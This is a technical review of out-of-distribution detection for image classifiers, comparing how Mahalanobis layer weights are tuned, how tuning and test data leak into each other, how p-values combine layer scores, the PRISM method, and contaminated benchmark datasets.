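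Their other results show which detectors' results depend most on the choice of tuning outliers. KNN has one setting, the number of neighbours. ReAct, which caps large activations, and ASH, which removes small ones, also have one each. VRA and PLF reshape the activations with piecewise functions that have three and seven parameters respectively. The table gives the average near-OOD AUROC, in per cent, for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet as the test outliers.

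| Detector | Parameters | Tuned on Tiny ImageNet | Tuned on FGSM images | Tuned on Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KNN | 1 | 80.2 | 79.6 | 79.6 |
| ReAct | 1 | 80.8 | 78.0 | 73.5 |
| ASH | 1 | 78.2 | 79.9 | 79.6 |
| VRA | 3 | 80.6 | 77.9 | 64.6 |
| PLF | 7 | 80.8 | 80.2 | 69.1 |

Changing the tuning outliers can reverse the conclusions about ASH and PLF, even with the same classifier and test images. When the detectors are tuned on Tiny ImageNet, ASH is the worst and the other four are within a point of each other. When they are tuned on Gaussian noise, ASH ties with KNN for the best result and PLF drops from joint first to fourth.

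The detectors with more parameters generally varied more, although VRA was less stable than PLF despite having fewer parameters. On a ResNet, Lee and colleagues' detector has about five layer weights and a perturbation size, so it has more parameters than VRA and fewer than PLF. It is therefore plausible that its results depend strongly on the tuning outliers, but this comparison doesn't establish how strongly.

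The Tiny ImageNet column is not perfectly comparable with the others, because Mondal and colleagues took it from the published benchmark, whose search procedure may differ from theirs, and because Tiny ImageNet also makes up half of the test average. Noise and FGSM images can each give different tuning sets, depending on the strength chosen. Mondal and colleagues tried three levels of each and found that the noise level significantly changed the results.

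Gomes and colleagues found that the choice of tuning dataset had a moderate effect on a version of IGEOOD that uses only the logits and tunes only a temperature. Its average TNR ranged from 63% to 72% across nine tuning datasets. So even when a method tunes a single parameter, the choice of tuning data can change its result by as much as the improvements many papers claim. However, they also report that the methods they compared behaved consistently across the tuning datasets.

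### The missing comparison

Changing the tuning data can change a detector's result by tens of points, and the effect varies greatly between networks, detectors and test outliers. Lee and colleagues show that layer-weighted Mahalanobis performs much worse when its weights are fitted on FGSM images instead of matched outliers, and Krumpl and colleagues show that different real outliers lead to different weights. These results don't isolate how much of a published score comes from taking the tuning and test outliers from the same source.

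Researchers have put more effort into avoiding leakage from tuning outliers than into measuring it. For example, *Generalized ODIN* removed ODIN's need for tuning outliers in 2020. This made later results easier to trust, but it did not show how inflated the earlier ones were.

Measuring the inflation would require tuning the same detector on three sets of outliers, one from the same source as the test outliers, one related to them and one unrelated. For the ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, with SVHN images as the test outliers, these sets could be 1,000 other SVHN images, 1,000 photographs of letters and digits from a different collection, and 1,000 images of textures. The network, layers, ID images and perturbation size would have to stay the same. If the perturbation size varied, its effect would be mixed up with that of the layer weights. Comparing each tuned detector with one that uses equal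 weights would show whether the tuning set helped or did harm.

If the related photographs worked almost as well as other SVHN images, the high score would reflect knowledge of digits in general, which a user who expects digits could get without samples from the exact source. If they worked much worse, that would suggest the score depends on details of SVHN itself. If all three sets gave nearly the same result, same-source tuning would have inflated the score very little, however questionable the procedure. The experiment would need to be repeated on several networks, because Lee and colleagues' DenseNet and ResNet reacted very differently to the same change.

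## Setting layer weights without outliers of the test kind

Without examples of future outliers, users can't fit the layer weights as Lee and colleagues did. Users can instead set the weights by a rule, fit them on substitutes for real outliers, or replace the layer scores with p-values. They can also do without layer weights by joining the features of all layers before measuring distance.

### Fixed weights

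In the Gaussian model, the ideal layer weights are $S^{-1}\delta$, where $S$ is the covariance of the layer scores on ID images and $\delta$ is the amount by which outliers raise each score. ID images are enough to estimate $S$ but reveal nothing about $\delta$, so any fixed rule amounts to a guess about $\delta$. If the layer scores are independent and have standard deviations $v_\ell$, the weights $\alpha_\ell$ are ideal when $\delta_\ell$ is proportional to $\alpha_\ell v_\ell^2$. This shows what each rule assumes:

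| Rule | Weight of layer $\ell$ | Outliers for which the rule is ideal |
|---|---|---|
| One layer | 1 for that layer, 0 for the others | They raise only that layer's score |
| Equal weights | 1 | They raise each score in proportion to its variance |
| Standardised scores | $1/v_\ell$ | They raise every score by the same number of standard deviations |

Equal weights on raw scores give the most influence to the layers whose scores vary most, and there is no general reason to expect those layers to be the best detectors. Standardising each layer's scores first is a more neutral choice and takes only one pass of ID images through the network. Anthony and Kamnitsas did this within each branch of their multi-branch detector.

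Standardising layer scores before summing them can change the detection rate a lot. Suppose two layers have 64 and 512 Gaussian features, so their scores have standard deviations of about 11 and 32, and outliers raise only the narrow layer's score, by three standard deviations. If the sums are roughly normal, a threshold that keeps 95% of ID images catches 26% of these outliers with raw scores and 68% with standardised ones. If the outliers instead raise only the wide layer's score by three standard deviations, the threshold catches 88% with raw scores and 68% with standardised ones.

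Adding layers to the sum makes it harder to detect outliers that show up at only one layer. If outliers raise one of five independent scores by three standard deviations, the standardised sum detects 38% of them, while that layer's score alone would detect 91%. If they raise all five scores by one standard deviation, the sum detects 72% and any single layer's score only 26%.

Standardising also ignores correlation, so layers that carry nearly the same information are counted several times. This can also be corrected using ID images. If $R$ is the correlation matrix of the standardised scores on these images, the weights $R^{-1}\mathbf{1}$ are ideal for outliers that raise every score by the same number of standard deviations. For example, if two layers have a correlation of 0.9 and a third is independent of both, the first two get weights of about 0.53 each and the third gets 1.

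Krumpl and colleagues tested equal weights with Mahalanobis++, which measures the distance on unit-length features. Averaged over ImageNet and their medical and industrial benchmarks, combining the layers raised AUROC from 88.37% for the last layer alone to 90.12% and cut FPR95 from 39.44% to 32.06%. They give no separate result for standardised scores. Equal weights had also helped on chest X-rays but had done worse than the last layer alone on text.

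Magesh and colleagues report poor results for a majority vote, which they call naive averaging. The detector flags an image if at least half of the scores exceed their respective thresholds. This rule misses outliers that only one or two layers can detect, and it doesn't account for how far a score lies above its threshold. The result is therefore weak evidence against adding up standardised scores.

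### Noise, adversarial images and held-out classes

Layer weights can be fitted on substitutes for real outliers, such as the FGSM images that Lee and colleagues used, but the result depends on how closely the substitutes resemble the outliers that appear later. Mondal and colleagues compared FGSM images with two other substitutes, Gaussian noise and classes held out from the training set.

For the noise images, they drew every pixel value from a Gaussian with mean 128 and a standard deviation of 32, 64 or 128. For the FGSM images, they shifted pixels by 0.005, 0.01 or 0.1. Held-out classes have the advantage of being real photographs, and they resemble the ID images in everything but their subject. The method works as follows:

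1. Remove $M$ of the training classes at random.
2. Train a new copy of the network on the remaining classes.
3. Draw $S$ balanced tuning sets, with images from the remaining classes as ID data and images from the removed classes as outliers.
4. Repeat these steps until there are $N$ networks, each with different classes removed.
5. Find the detector settings $\phi$ with the highest average AUROC over all networks and tuning sets:

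$$\bar A(\phi) = \frac{1}{NS}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{S}\mathrm{AUROC}_{ij}(\phi)$$

6. Do this for several values of $M$, compute each average again on freshly drawn tuning sets, and keep the settings with the highest value.
7. Apply those settings to the original network, which was trained on all the classes.

Averaging over many networks prevents the settings from depending on one choice of removed classes, but training those networks takes a lot of computation. For CIFAR-10, Mondal and colleagues tried five values of $M$ with ten random choices each, so they trained 50 extra networks. They trained 80 for CIFAR-100, 12 for the 200-class version of ImageNet, and 30 for each of two architectures on the full ImageNet. They consider this manageable for image classifiers but computationally demanding for large language models.

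Held-out classes worked best for the detectors with the most parameters. On the two CIFAR datasets, they gave PLF and VRA each their highest AUROC on 10 of 12 combinations of ID and outlier dataset. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, they were best for PLF on all five outlier datasets according to the paper's text, but on only three according to its results. Noise did better on textures (95.36% to 90.28%) and slightly better on OpenImage-O. For ASH, which has one parameter, held-out classes were never the best tuning data in 15 ImageNet comparisons.

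Mondal and colleagues also compared their settings with those from OpenOOD's own tuning outliers. The table gives the change in AUROC, in points, from using held-out classes instead:

| ID data | Near-OOD, mean of five detectors | Far-OOD, mean of five detectors | Near-OOD, PLF | Far-OOD, PLF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | −0.3 | 0.0 | −3.0 | −2.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | −0.2 | −0.3 | +0.1 | −0.3 |
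| ImageNet, 200 classes | +0.2 | −1.7 | +0.5 | −3.3 |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | −0.1 | −1.6 | +1.3 | −3.4 |

They describe the two kinds of tuning as generally comparable. This is fair for near-OOD images, apart from PLF and VRA in some cases. But on both versions of ImageNet, all five detectors became worse at finding far outliers when tuned on held-out classes. These classes come from the same collection as the ID images, so they give no example of an unfamiliar style or texture. An unfair advantage for OpenOOD's settings may also explain part of the gap, since its tuning outliers for ImageNet share a source with one far-OOD test set.

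The rule for choosing $M$ is questionable because changing $M$ changes the networks and the held-out classes, so the rule can favour whichever value makes the simulated task easiest. With 200 ImageNet classes, the rule picked a value for ASH, KNN and PLF with the lowest average test AUROC of the four candidates, though it was only about 0.9 points lower than the best.

Mondal and colleagues tested only detectors that use a single layer. To fit Mahalanobis layer weights in the same way, one would estimate new class means and covariances for each reduced network, standardise that network's layer scores and fit one regression on all the tuning sets. Without standardisation, the weights might not transfer to the original network, whose scores may have a different scale. Since the held-out classes share the colours and textures of the ID images, this regression would probably give more weight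 to late layers and too little to the early ones that detect noise or unfamiliar textures.

### Turning layer scores into p-values

Another way to make layers comparable is to replace each score with its rank among ID images. Magesh and colleagues set aside $n$ ID images $x_1, \dots, x_n$ for calibration and compute a p-value for every layer:

$$\hat q_\ell(x) = \frac{1 + \#\{j : s_\ell(x_j) \ge s_\ell(x)\}}{n+1}$$

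If four of 999 calibration images score at least as high as the new image, the new image's p-value is 5/1000, or 0.005. A small p-value means few ID images look as unusual at that layer. Because p-values depend only on ranks, they are comparable across layers even when the raw scores differ in scale or have long tails.

A new ID image comes from the same distribution as the calibration images, so all $n+1$ ranks are equally likely (ignoring ties), and the probability that its p-value is at most $t$ is at most $t$. But with $K$ layers, flagging an image whenever any p-value falls below $\alpha$ could wrongly flag up to a fraction $K\alpha$ of ID images. The Bonferroni correction lowers the threshold to $\alpha/K$. The probability of wrongly flagging an ID image is then at most $\alpha$, even if the layers are correlated, because the false-alarm probabilities of the individual layers add up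 to at most $\alpha$.

Magesh and colleagues use a version of the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which also takes into account how many layers look unusual. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, $\hat q_{(1)} \le \dots \le \hat q_{(K)}$, and flags the image if at least one of them satisfies

$$\hat q_{(i)} \le a_i, \qquad a_i = \frac{i\,\alpha}{C K}, \qquad C = \sum_{j=1}^{K}\frac1j$$

For five layers and $\alpha = 0.1$, the new procedure's thresholds are about 0.009, 0.018, 0.026, 0.035 and 0.044, while Bonferroni uses 0.02 for every layer. The new procedure flags an image with p-values of 0.03 at four layers, but Bonferroni does not. Bonferroni flags an image with a p-value of 0.015 at one layer and ordinary values elsewhere, but the new procedure does not.

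**What the guarantee covers.** Suppose the procedure flags an ID image, and let $m$ be the largest $i$ for which the condition holds. Exactly $m$ layers then have p-values of at most $a_m$. Split the false alarm equally among them, so that each gets a share of $1/m$. A layer whose p-value lies between $a_{j-1}$ and $a_j$ (with $a_0 = 0$) can get a share only if $m \ge j$, so its share is at most $1/j$. If the p-value is uniform, it falls in that interval with probability $\alpha/(CK)$. Adding over layers and intervals gives

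$$P(\text{flag} \mid \text{ID}) \le \sum_{\ell=1}^{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\frac1j\cdot\frac{\alpha}{CK} = \frac{\alpha}{C}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\frac1j = \alpha$$

The argument makes no assumption about how the layers depend on each other, which matters because all the scores come from the same image.

This bound applies to the false-alarm rate averaged over possible calibration sets, but a user has only one set, which may give a higher rate. Magesh and colleagues therefore multiply $C$ by $1+\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is a safety margin (unrelated to the size of an input perturbation). They prove that, if calibration sets are large enough, the false-alarm rate then stays below $\alpha$ for at least a fraction $1-\delta$ of them, where $\delta$ is now a small probability chosen in advance. With five layers, $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, the rate at which one layer's p-value falls below the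 smallest threshold varies between calibration sets, with a relative standard deviation of about 22% for sets of 5,000 images and 50% for sets of 1,000.

The guarantee requires calibration images that are typical of new ID images. Magesh and colleagues took theirs from the training set. If the classifier had also been trained on those images, their scores would tend to be too low, and new ID images would cause too many false alarms. But in the experiments, the false-alarm rate stayed within the bound for all four classifiers.

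The guarantee does not cover the detection rate, because that depends on the distribution of the p-values on outliers and the proof uses only their distribution on ID images. A program that ignored the image and drew five random numbers between 0 and 1 as its p-values would satisfy the guarantee, but would flag outliers no more often than ID images. A real detector can do even worse if outliers have unusually low scores, as inputs with short feature vectors did in SwinV2. Their p-values are then close to 1, and the detector almost never flags them. Magesh and colleagues acknowledge that no one can guarantee a detection rate without knowing something about the outliers.

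They measured detection instead, using the Mahalanobis scores at five ResNet layers or four DenseNet layers. The table gives the percentage of outliers caught at a false-alarm rate of 10%:

| Network and training set | SVHN, last layer | SVHN, all layers | LSUN, last layer | LSUN, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 82.8 | 87.9 | 91.0 | 98.1 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 93.0 | 93.2 | 84.1 | 96.4 |
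| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 61.8 | 64.6 | 34.0 | 86.2 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 62.2 | 62.8 | 92.2 | 92.9 |

Combining the layers never hurt detection in these eight cases, and it greatly improved detection on LSUN for the ResNet trained on CIFAR-100. The gains on SVHN were small. For the ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC on SVHN rose from 93.86% to 95.34%. Lee and colleagues started from almost the same value, 93.9%, and reached 98.4% by fitting layer weights on other SVHN images. Combining p-values achieved about a third of that gain. The rest may have depended on having examples of SVHN, although another way of combining the layers might achieve more of it from ID data alone.

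Because p-values put any score on the same scale, Magesh and colleagues could also add scores from Gram matrices and an energy score based on the softmax. For the ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, the combination detected between 97.0% and 98.0% of outliers from each of four datasets. But every additional score makes the thresholds stricter, so adding a weak one reduces detection. For the DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, the Gram scores alone detected 78.15% of SVHN images, and adding the Mahalanobis scores reduced this to 70.80%.

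Magesh and colleagues also describe a related method from *A Statistical Framework for Efficient Out of Distribution Detection in Deep Neural Networks* (Haroush, Frostig and colleagues, 2021). It reduces a convolutional network's feature maps to one statistic per layer, combines these into a single score, and ranks that score among the scores of ID images. This gives a single p-value, so the threshold needs no correction for the number of layers. The false-alarm guarantee again holds on average over calibration sets.

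That method draws on two tests, by Fisher and by Simes. Fisher's test adds up the logarithms of the p-values, so it is more sensitive to weak evidence at many layers, while Simes's is more sensitive to strong evidence at one layer. Suppose there are five independent layers. If each has a p-value of 0.05, Fisher's combined p-value is about 0.0009 and Simes's is 0.05. If one has a p-value of 0.001 and the other four have 0.5, Fisher's is 0.036 and Simes's is 0.005. Using p-values therefore still requires choosing between adding up evidence across layers and looking for one unusual layer.

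### One Gaussian for all layers

An equal-weight sum of layer scores ignores how the features of different layers vary together. If the covariance between layers were zero, the Mahalanobis distance on the concatenated features would equal the sum of the separate distances to the same class. But later layers depend on earlier ones, and an unusual combination of features across layers can reveal an outlier that looks ordinary at each layer.

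Suppose two layers each have one feature with mean 0 and variance 1, and the two features have a correlation of 0.9. For an input with values of 1.5 and −1.5, the separate squared distances add up to 4.5, but the joint squared distance is 45. For values of 1.5 and 1.5, the sum is still 4.5, but the joint squared distance is 2.4 because the two deviations largely repeat the same information.

PRISM, the method of Krumpl and colleagues, fits one model to the joined features, using only ID images. It pools each layer's features into a vector $z^{(\ell)}$, scales every vector to length 1, and joins them:

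$$z(x) = \left[\frac{z^{(1)}}{\lVert z^{(1)}\rVert}, \dots, \frac{z^{(L)}}{\lVert z^{(L)}\rVert}\right]$$

For a ResNet-18, $L$ is 4 and the joined vector has $64+128+256+512 = 960$ features. PRISM then finds the 512 directions in which ID features vary most. If the columns of $W$ are these directions and $\hat\mu_0$ is the mean of all ID features, the projection of an input is $u = W^\top(z-\hat\mu_0)$. The method computes two quantities from it:

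$$s_{\text{proj}} = \min_c\,(u-\hat\mu_c^u)^\top(\hat\Sigma^u)^{-1}(u-\hat\mu_c^u), \qquad s_{\text{res}} = \lVert z-\hat\mu_0\rVert^2 - \lVert u\rVert^2$$

The first, $s_{\text{proj}}$, is the Mahalanobis score within the 512 directions, with class means $\hat\mu_c^u$ and a tied covariance $\hat\Sigma^u$. The second, the residual score $s_{\text{res}}$, is the squared length of the component outside those directions. The final score is the product $s_{\text{proj}}\cdot s_{\text{res}}$.

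Krumpl and colleagues point out that a product needs no coefficient to balance its two parts. Using a product is still a choice of balance, because it ranks inputs in the same order as the sum of the two logarithms with equal weights. An input with twice the usual distance and half the usual residual therefore gets an ordinary score.

Layer weights also survive in a hidden form. Multiplying one layer's features by a constant would not change a full Mahalanobis distance, but it would change which directions vary most and how large the residual is. Scaling every layer's vector to length 1 prevents layers with large activations from dominating both. The averages over ImageNet and the medical and industrial benchmarks, in per cent, show how much each step contributes:

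| Detector | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer, unit-length features | 88.37 | 39.44 |
| Separate distances at each layer, equal weights | 90.12 | 32.06 |
| One distance on the joined features | 92.81 | 24.84 |
| PRISM | 93.47 | 23.65 |
| PRISM without scaling each layer to length 1 | 87.87 | 36.82 |

Most of the improvement over equal weights comes from joining the features. The projection and the residual add only 0.66 points of AUROC. The residual alone did better than the full method on the medical benchmarks (95.72% versus 94.86%), but it reached only 76.39% on ImageNet.

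The medical results are the strongest evidence for PRISM. Its AUROC was 92.0% on MIDOG and 92.6% on PhaKIR. On both datasets, it improved on the last layer by about three-quarters as much as Lee and colleagues' detector did with layer weights fitted on outliers. On industrial images of almonds, wheat and other foods, PRISM averaged 96.56%, slightly more than Mahalanobis++ (96.12%) and less than a detector based on Gram matrices (97.55%).

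Natural images give a more mixed picture. Krumpl and colleagues added a third category, "extreme" outliers, to the near and far outliers of the existing benchmark. For a CIFAR network these are microscope images and industrial photographs, and for ImageNet they are handwritten digits and small pictures of clothes. Averaging the AUROCs within each category gives, in per cent:

| ID data | Detector | Near | Far | Extreme |
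|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Mahalanobis++ | 88.1 | 93.5 | 91.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | PRISM | 89.2 | 95.1 | 99.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | Mahalanobis++ | 74.1 | 83.3 | 84.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | PRISM | 74.1 | 88.5 | 97.2 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Mahalanobis++ | 80.9 | 92.3 | 96.4 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | PRISM | 76.1 | 94.3 | 99.5 |

PRISM's advantage grows as the outliers become less like the ID images. On ImageNet, its overall average is 0.08 points higher than that of Mahalanobis++, but it would be 1.4 points lower without the extreme outliers. On near outliers for CIFAR-100, even the maximum softmax probability, at 80.3%, does better than PRISM. Lower layers evidently add more noise than signal when only the subject of the image differs.

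PRISM uses no outliers to set its parameters, but its designers could still compare versions on the benchmarks. They got 93.47% by multiplying the two parts and 93.24% by adding them, and they cite the better result as a reason for choosing the product. They also tested between 128 and 768 directions, which changed the AUROC by less than half a point. Differences this small can't explain PRISM's lead of about 5 points over Mahalanobis++, but they could change which method scores higher in a closer comparison.

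### Data, cost and guarantees

The approaches differ more in cost than in the data they need:

| Approach | Data | Extra cost | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standardised sum | ID images | One pass to find means and standard deviations | None from the weights |
| Noise or FGSM images | ID images and generated outliers | A search for settings | None from the weights |
| Held-out classes | Labelled ID training images | Between 12 and 80 newly trained networks | None from the weights |
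| p-values | ID images, some kept for calibration | Ranking each score among the calibration images | False-alarm rate for most calibration sets |
| PRISM | Labelled ID training images | One projection and one Gaussian; under 1% more time per image in batches of 16 or more | None from the method |

All of them also need labelled ID images to estimate the class means. A threshold set on separate calibration images controls the average false-alarm rate of any finished detector, so the guarantee distinguishes the approaches less than it appears to. For example, ranking PRISM's score among those of ID calibration images would give the same protection as the method of Haroush and colleagues. No approach in the table guarantees detecting a given share of outliers.

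No experiment compares all of these approaches on the same networks. Mondal and colleagues did not test layer weights. Magesh and colleagues and Krumpl and colleagues used different classifiers and different outliers. For an existing classifier, the standardised sum is a sensible baseline because it takes almost no extra work. The evidence for PRISM is better when outliers may differ in texture or style, as in the medical benchmarks. If the likely outliers are new classes of similar-looking objects, the ImageNet results support using only the last layer.

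## Leakage that remains when no outliers are used for tuning

A detector's score can be misleading even if nobody tuned it on outliers. The supposed outliers in the test set may come from a class the network was trained on, or their images may contain objects from the ID classes. Either problem usually makes the detector look worse than it is. The pretraining data may also have included the outlier classes, which can bias the result in either direction.

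### A training class posing as an outlier

An easy way to get near-OOD inputs is to treat one class of the ID dataset as OOD. This is sound only if the researcher first removes that class from the data used to train the classifier and fit the Gaussians.

*Decodable but Not Detectable*, a preprint by the independent researcher Vishnu Bindu Balachandran, describes a test that skipped this step. The network sorted scanned documents by type. Memos served as the outliers, although they were in both the training data and the data used to fit the detector. The detector switches off random sets of attention heads, the parts of a transformer that combine information from different positions in the input. It summarises the effect on the features in 77 numbers and computes a Mahalanobis distance from them. The detector's AUROC was 0.326, so it usually rated memos as more ordinary than the other documents.

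Balachandran then deleted the memos and retrained the network. The average AUROCs over five training runs were:

| Method | Memos in the training and fitting data | Memos removed |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbation-based detector | 0.326 | 0.911 |
| Mahalanobis distance on ordinary features | 0.555 | 0.937 |
| KNN on ordinary features | 0.634 | 0.924 |
| Linear classifier trained on labelled outliers | 1.000 | 0.985 |

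The fault made all three detectors look much worse. For the ordinary Mahalanobis distance, the AUROC ranged from 0.31 to 0.72 across runs, so the detector could have looked worse than chance or mediocre, depending on the run.

A training class treated as an outlier should score at chance on average. If each training class in turn is treated as the outlier against all the others, with the same fitted detector and the same number of test inputs per class, every pair of classes is compared twice, in opposite directions, so the AUROCs average exactly 0.5. An individual class can score above or below 0.5, and memos apparently lay closer to the centre of the fitted data than most other documents did.

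In the last row of the table, a classifier trained on labelled outliers separated the memos perfectly, because the network had learned to distinguish them from other documents. Layer weights fitted on memos might use some of that information, while a detector tuned only on ID data could not. This leakage could therefore make tuning on test outliers look more valuable than it is.

### A test for leaked classes

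Balachandran turned this contrast into a test that needs no retraining of the network. It raises an alarm if a linear classifier separates the supposed outliers from ID inputs with an AUROC of at least 0.95, while the better of Mahalanobis and KNN stays below 0.65. A new class that is merely difficult to detect should also be harder for the linear classifier to separate. In a set of newsgroup posts, for example, the detectors scored between 0.51 and 0.60 on a held-out class about Mac hardware, but the linear classifier reached only 0.882, below the threshold for an alarm.

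To check the test, Balachandran trained a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer on each of the two CIFAR datasets and built 52 cases from these four networks. In 20 cases, the outlier classes were also in the data used to fit the detector, and the test flagged 18 of them. It raised no alarm in 31 of the 32 clean cases. Both misses involved cats, which the detectors rated as fairly unusual even when the fitting data included cats. The false alarm came from CIFAR-10 images presented to a CIFAR-100 network, which is a hard but legitimate near-OOD pair.

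Twenty of the clean cases used the same networks and outlier classes as the leaked ones, but left those classes out of the fitting data. The better detector's AUROC was between 0.25 and 0.78 with the leak and between 0.81 and 1.00 without it. This is strong evidence that the fitting data caused the low scores. The comparison is less useful for finding leaks, because anyone who can remove the suspect class from the fitting data already knows it is there.

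The results of 18 of 20 and 31 of 32 are also uncertain. Balachandran gives 95% intervals of 70–97% and 84–99%, and notes that the cases are not independent because they share four networks. On the memos that inspired the test, it raised an alarm in only two of five runs when it used ordinary features. All of this comes from a single-author preprint, in which Balachandran also retracts an earlier claim after finding that the analysis was circular. A concurrent paper by Ascarate and colleagues provides some support. Balachandran cites it as reporting that scores can collapse or reverse when a held-out class overlaps the normal data.

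Standard benchmarks should avoid this fault because they take their outliers from a different dataset. Balachandran ran the test on 24 such pairs of network and outlier dataset, and the only positive result was the false one on CIFAR-10.

But a different dataset can contain the same classes. STL-10, one of the outlier datasets, shares nine of its ten classes with CIFAR-10. The test did not flag this overlap, and the better detector reached AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.77 on the two CIFAR-10 networks. If OOD means a new class, most of those detections were false positives that counted as successes. The detectors probably responded to differences in how the two datasets were made.

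### ID objects in the outlier images

Outlier datasets for ImageNet often contain objects from ImageNet classes. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, inspected about 400 random images from each of the common datasets and counted those that showed such an object. Some overlaps come from the labels, such as the outlier class "hayfield" and the ImageNet class "hay". Others are accidental, as when a photograph labelled "sky" includes an aeroplane.

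A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose a share $c$ of the test outliers are really ID images, and that the detector scores them like any other ID images. If the detector's AUROC and FPR95 on the true outliers are $A$ and $F$, the measured values are

$$A_{\text{measured}} = (1-c)A + \frac{c}{2}, \qquad F_{\text{measured}} = (1-c)F + 0.95\,c$$

Even a perfect detector, with $A = 1$ and $F = 0$, then gets a poor result on several of these datasets:

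| Outlier dataset | Images with ID objects | Measured AUROC of a perfect detector | Measured FPR95 of a perfect detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% | 70% | 57% |
| Species | 57.0% | 72% | 54% |
| SSB-Hard | 41.6% | 79% | 40% |
| Textures | 25.6% | 87% | 24% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% | 90% | 19% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% | 98% | 5% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% | 99% | 2% |

Krumpl and colleagues found the cruise liner in the SSB-Hard dataset. A perfect detector would score only about 90% AUROC on a benchmark that averages SSB-Hard with a clean dataset.

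The formula also predicts that contamination shrinks the gap between detectors by a factor of $1-c$. The results of Bitterwolf and colleagues fit this well. For a ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, removing the ID images from the Places sample lowered FPR95 from 58.3% to 35.9% for the maximum softmax probability and from 55.3% to 28.8% for the Mahalanobis distance. This increased the Mahalanobis detector's lead from 3.0 to 7.1 points. Multiplying 7.1 by the predicted factor of 0.405 gives 2.9 points, close to the 3.0 measured on the contaminated sample.

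Real contamination is less uniform than in the model. The ConvNeXt's Mahalanobis detector accepted roughly 70% of the removed images instead of 95%, probably because many of the ID objects were small or in the background. Such images put better networks at a disadvantage. In one photograph of a flying fox, a vision transformer recognised the oranges in the background and accepted the image, which counted as an error. A weaker ResNet-50 classified the same image as a squirrel monkey, but with so little confidence that it rejected the image, which counted as a correct detection.

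Bitterwolf and colleagues built NINCO to avoid these problems. It has 5,879 images in 64 classes. They checked every image themselves and removed any that showed an ID object or were ambiguous. They displayed a vision transformer's five best guesses beside each image to help them remember the thousand ImageNet classes. This may slightly favour networks that resemble that transformer, since the inspectors could more easily miss an ID object that was missing from its guesses. They also chose varied and difficult classes, so average performance on NINCO does not estimate performance on the outliers a user will meet.

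Other researchers have cleaned datasets in similar ways. *OpenOOD* removed 2,502 Tiny ImageNet images whose classes overlap with CIFAR-100. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes ImageNet-OOD, another manually curated set for ImageNet, with 31,807 images from 637 classes.

### Outlier classes in the pretraining data

Many classifiers are pretrained on a large general dataset before they are trained on the ID classes. The pretraining data may therefore include classes that are later used as test outliers. NINCO allows a partial check, because some of its classes also appear in ImageNet-21k and others do not.

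Bitterwolf and colleagues tested seven architectures both with and without pretraining on ImageNet-21k. Averaging their results over those seven gives the following FPR95, in per cent:

| Detector | Absent classes, no pretraining | Absent classes, pretrained | Present classes, no pretraining | Present classes, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 72.5 | 65.4 | 68.9 | 55.0 |
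| Mahalanobis | 61.7 | 40.4 | 67.8 | 54.3 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 56.5 | 42.6 | 60.6 | 47.3 |

If pretraining helped because of familiarity with the outlier classes, it should help more on classes present in ImageNet-21k than on absent ones. This was true for the maximum softmax probability, which gained 14 points on present classes and 7 on absent ones. The Mahalanobis distance showed the opposite, gaining 13 points on present classes and 21 on absent ones. The relative distance gained about 13 points on present classes and 14 on absent ones.

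Bitterwolf and colleagues saw no substantial difference between the groups but urged caution because one group has only nine classes and the groups differ in difficulty. The vision transformer gained more on the present classes even with the Mahalanobis distance, while SwinV2 gained 19 points on the absent classes and lost 2 on the present ones. The data don't show that overlap inflates Mahalanobis results in general, but they are too limited to rule it out for a particular network.

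Pretraining on a class can do little to help the Mahalanobis distance detect it as an outlier later. A classifier trained on ImageNet-21k, which has a fur seal class, correctly labelled 92% of NINCO's images of Galápagos fur seals. But the Mahalanobis distance missed 98% of these images when used with a vision transformer pretrained on the same dataset and then trained on the standard ImageNet classes, which include sea lions but not fur seals. The later training may have blurred the distinction between the two animals, or the distinction may have survived only in directions that the distance gives little weight.

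Overlap can also hurt detection. In *Can Pre-trained Networks Detect Familiar Out-of-Distribution Data?*, Miyai, Yu and colleagues (2023) took networks pretrained on ImageNet and trained only a new final layer on smaller datasets. They used other images of ImageNet classes as outliers. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data and the maximum softmax probability as the detector, a ResNet-50 pretrained with class labels had an AUROC of 95.8%. The same architecture pretrained without labels, using MoCo v2, had only 69.4%, although both were about equally good at classifying CIFAR-10 and at detecting outliers unlike ImageNet images.

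Miyai and colleagues suggest that training with labels gathers each pretraining class into a compact cluster, which usually lies outside the regions assigned to the ID classes. Without labels, they think, images of a class are more scattered, and some land inside those regions. CLIP, pretrained on 400 million images and their captions, was also weak in this test, at 61.1% with a ResNet-50.

Measuring distances in the frozen features removed most of the problem. KNN reached almost 100% for every CIFAR-10 network Miyai and colleagues tried it on, including the one pretrained with MoCo v2. Image quality may explain part of this result, since the CIFAR images were enlarged from 32 by 32 pixels and the outliers were not. But when the ID data were Caltech-101, a collection of larger photographs, KNN still reached 96.4% with the MoCo v2 network, compared with 85.4% for the softmax score. They did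 not report Mahalanobis results in these comparisons, so it is uncertain whether that distance would do as well.

### When pretraining overlap counts as leakage

If users will deploy the same pretrained network, their detector can also use what the network learned about fur seals, so using it in the evaluation is not leakage. A good score on fur seals then fairly describes that network and detector, even if fur seals were in the pretraining data. Miyai and colleagues take this view, defining outliers by the classes of the final task and treating overlap with the pretraining data as a normal part of the problem.

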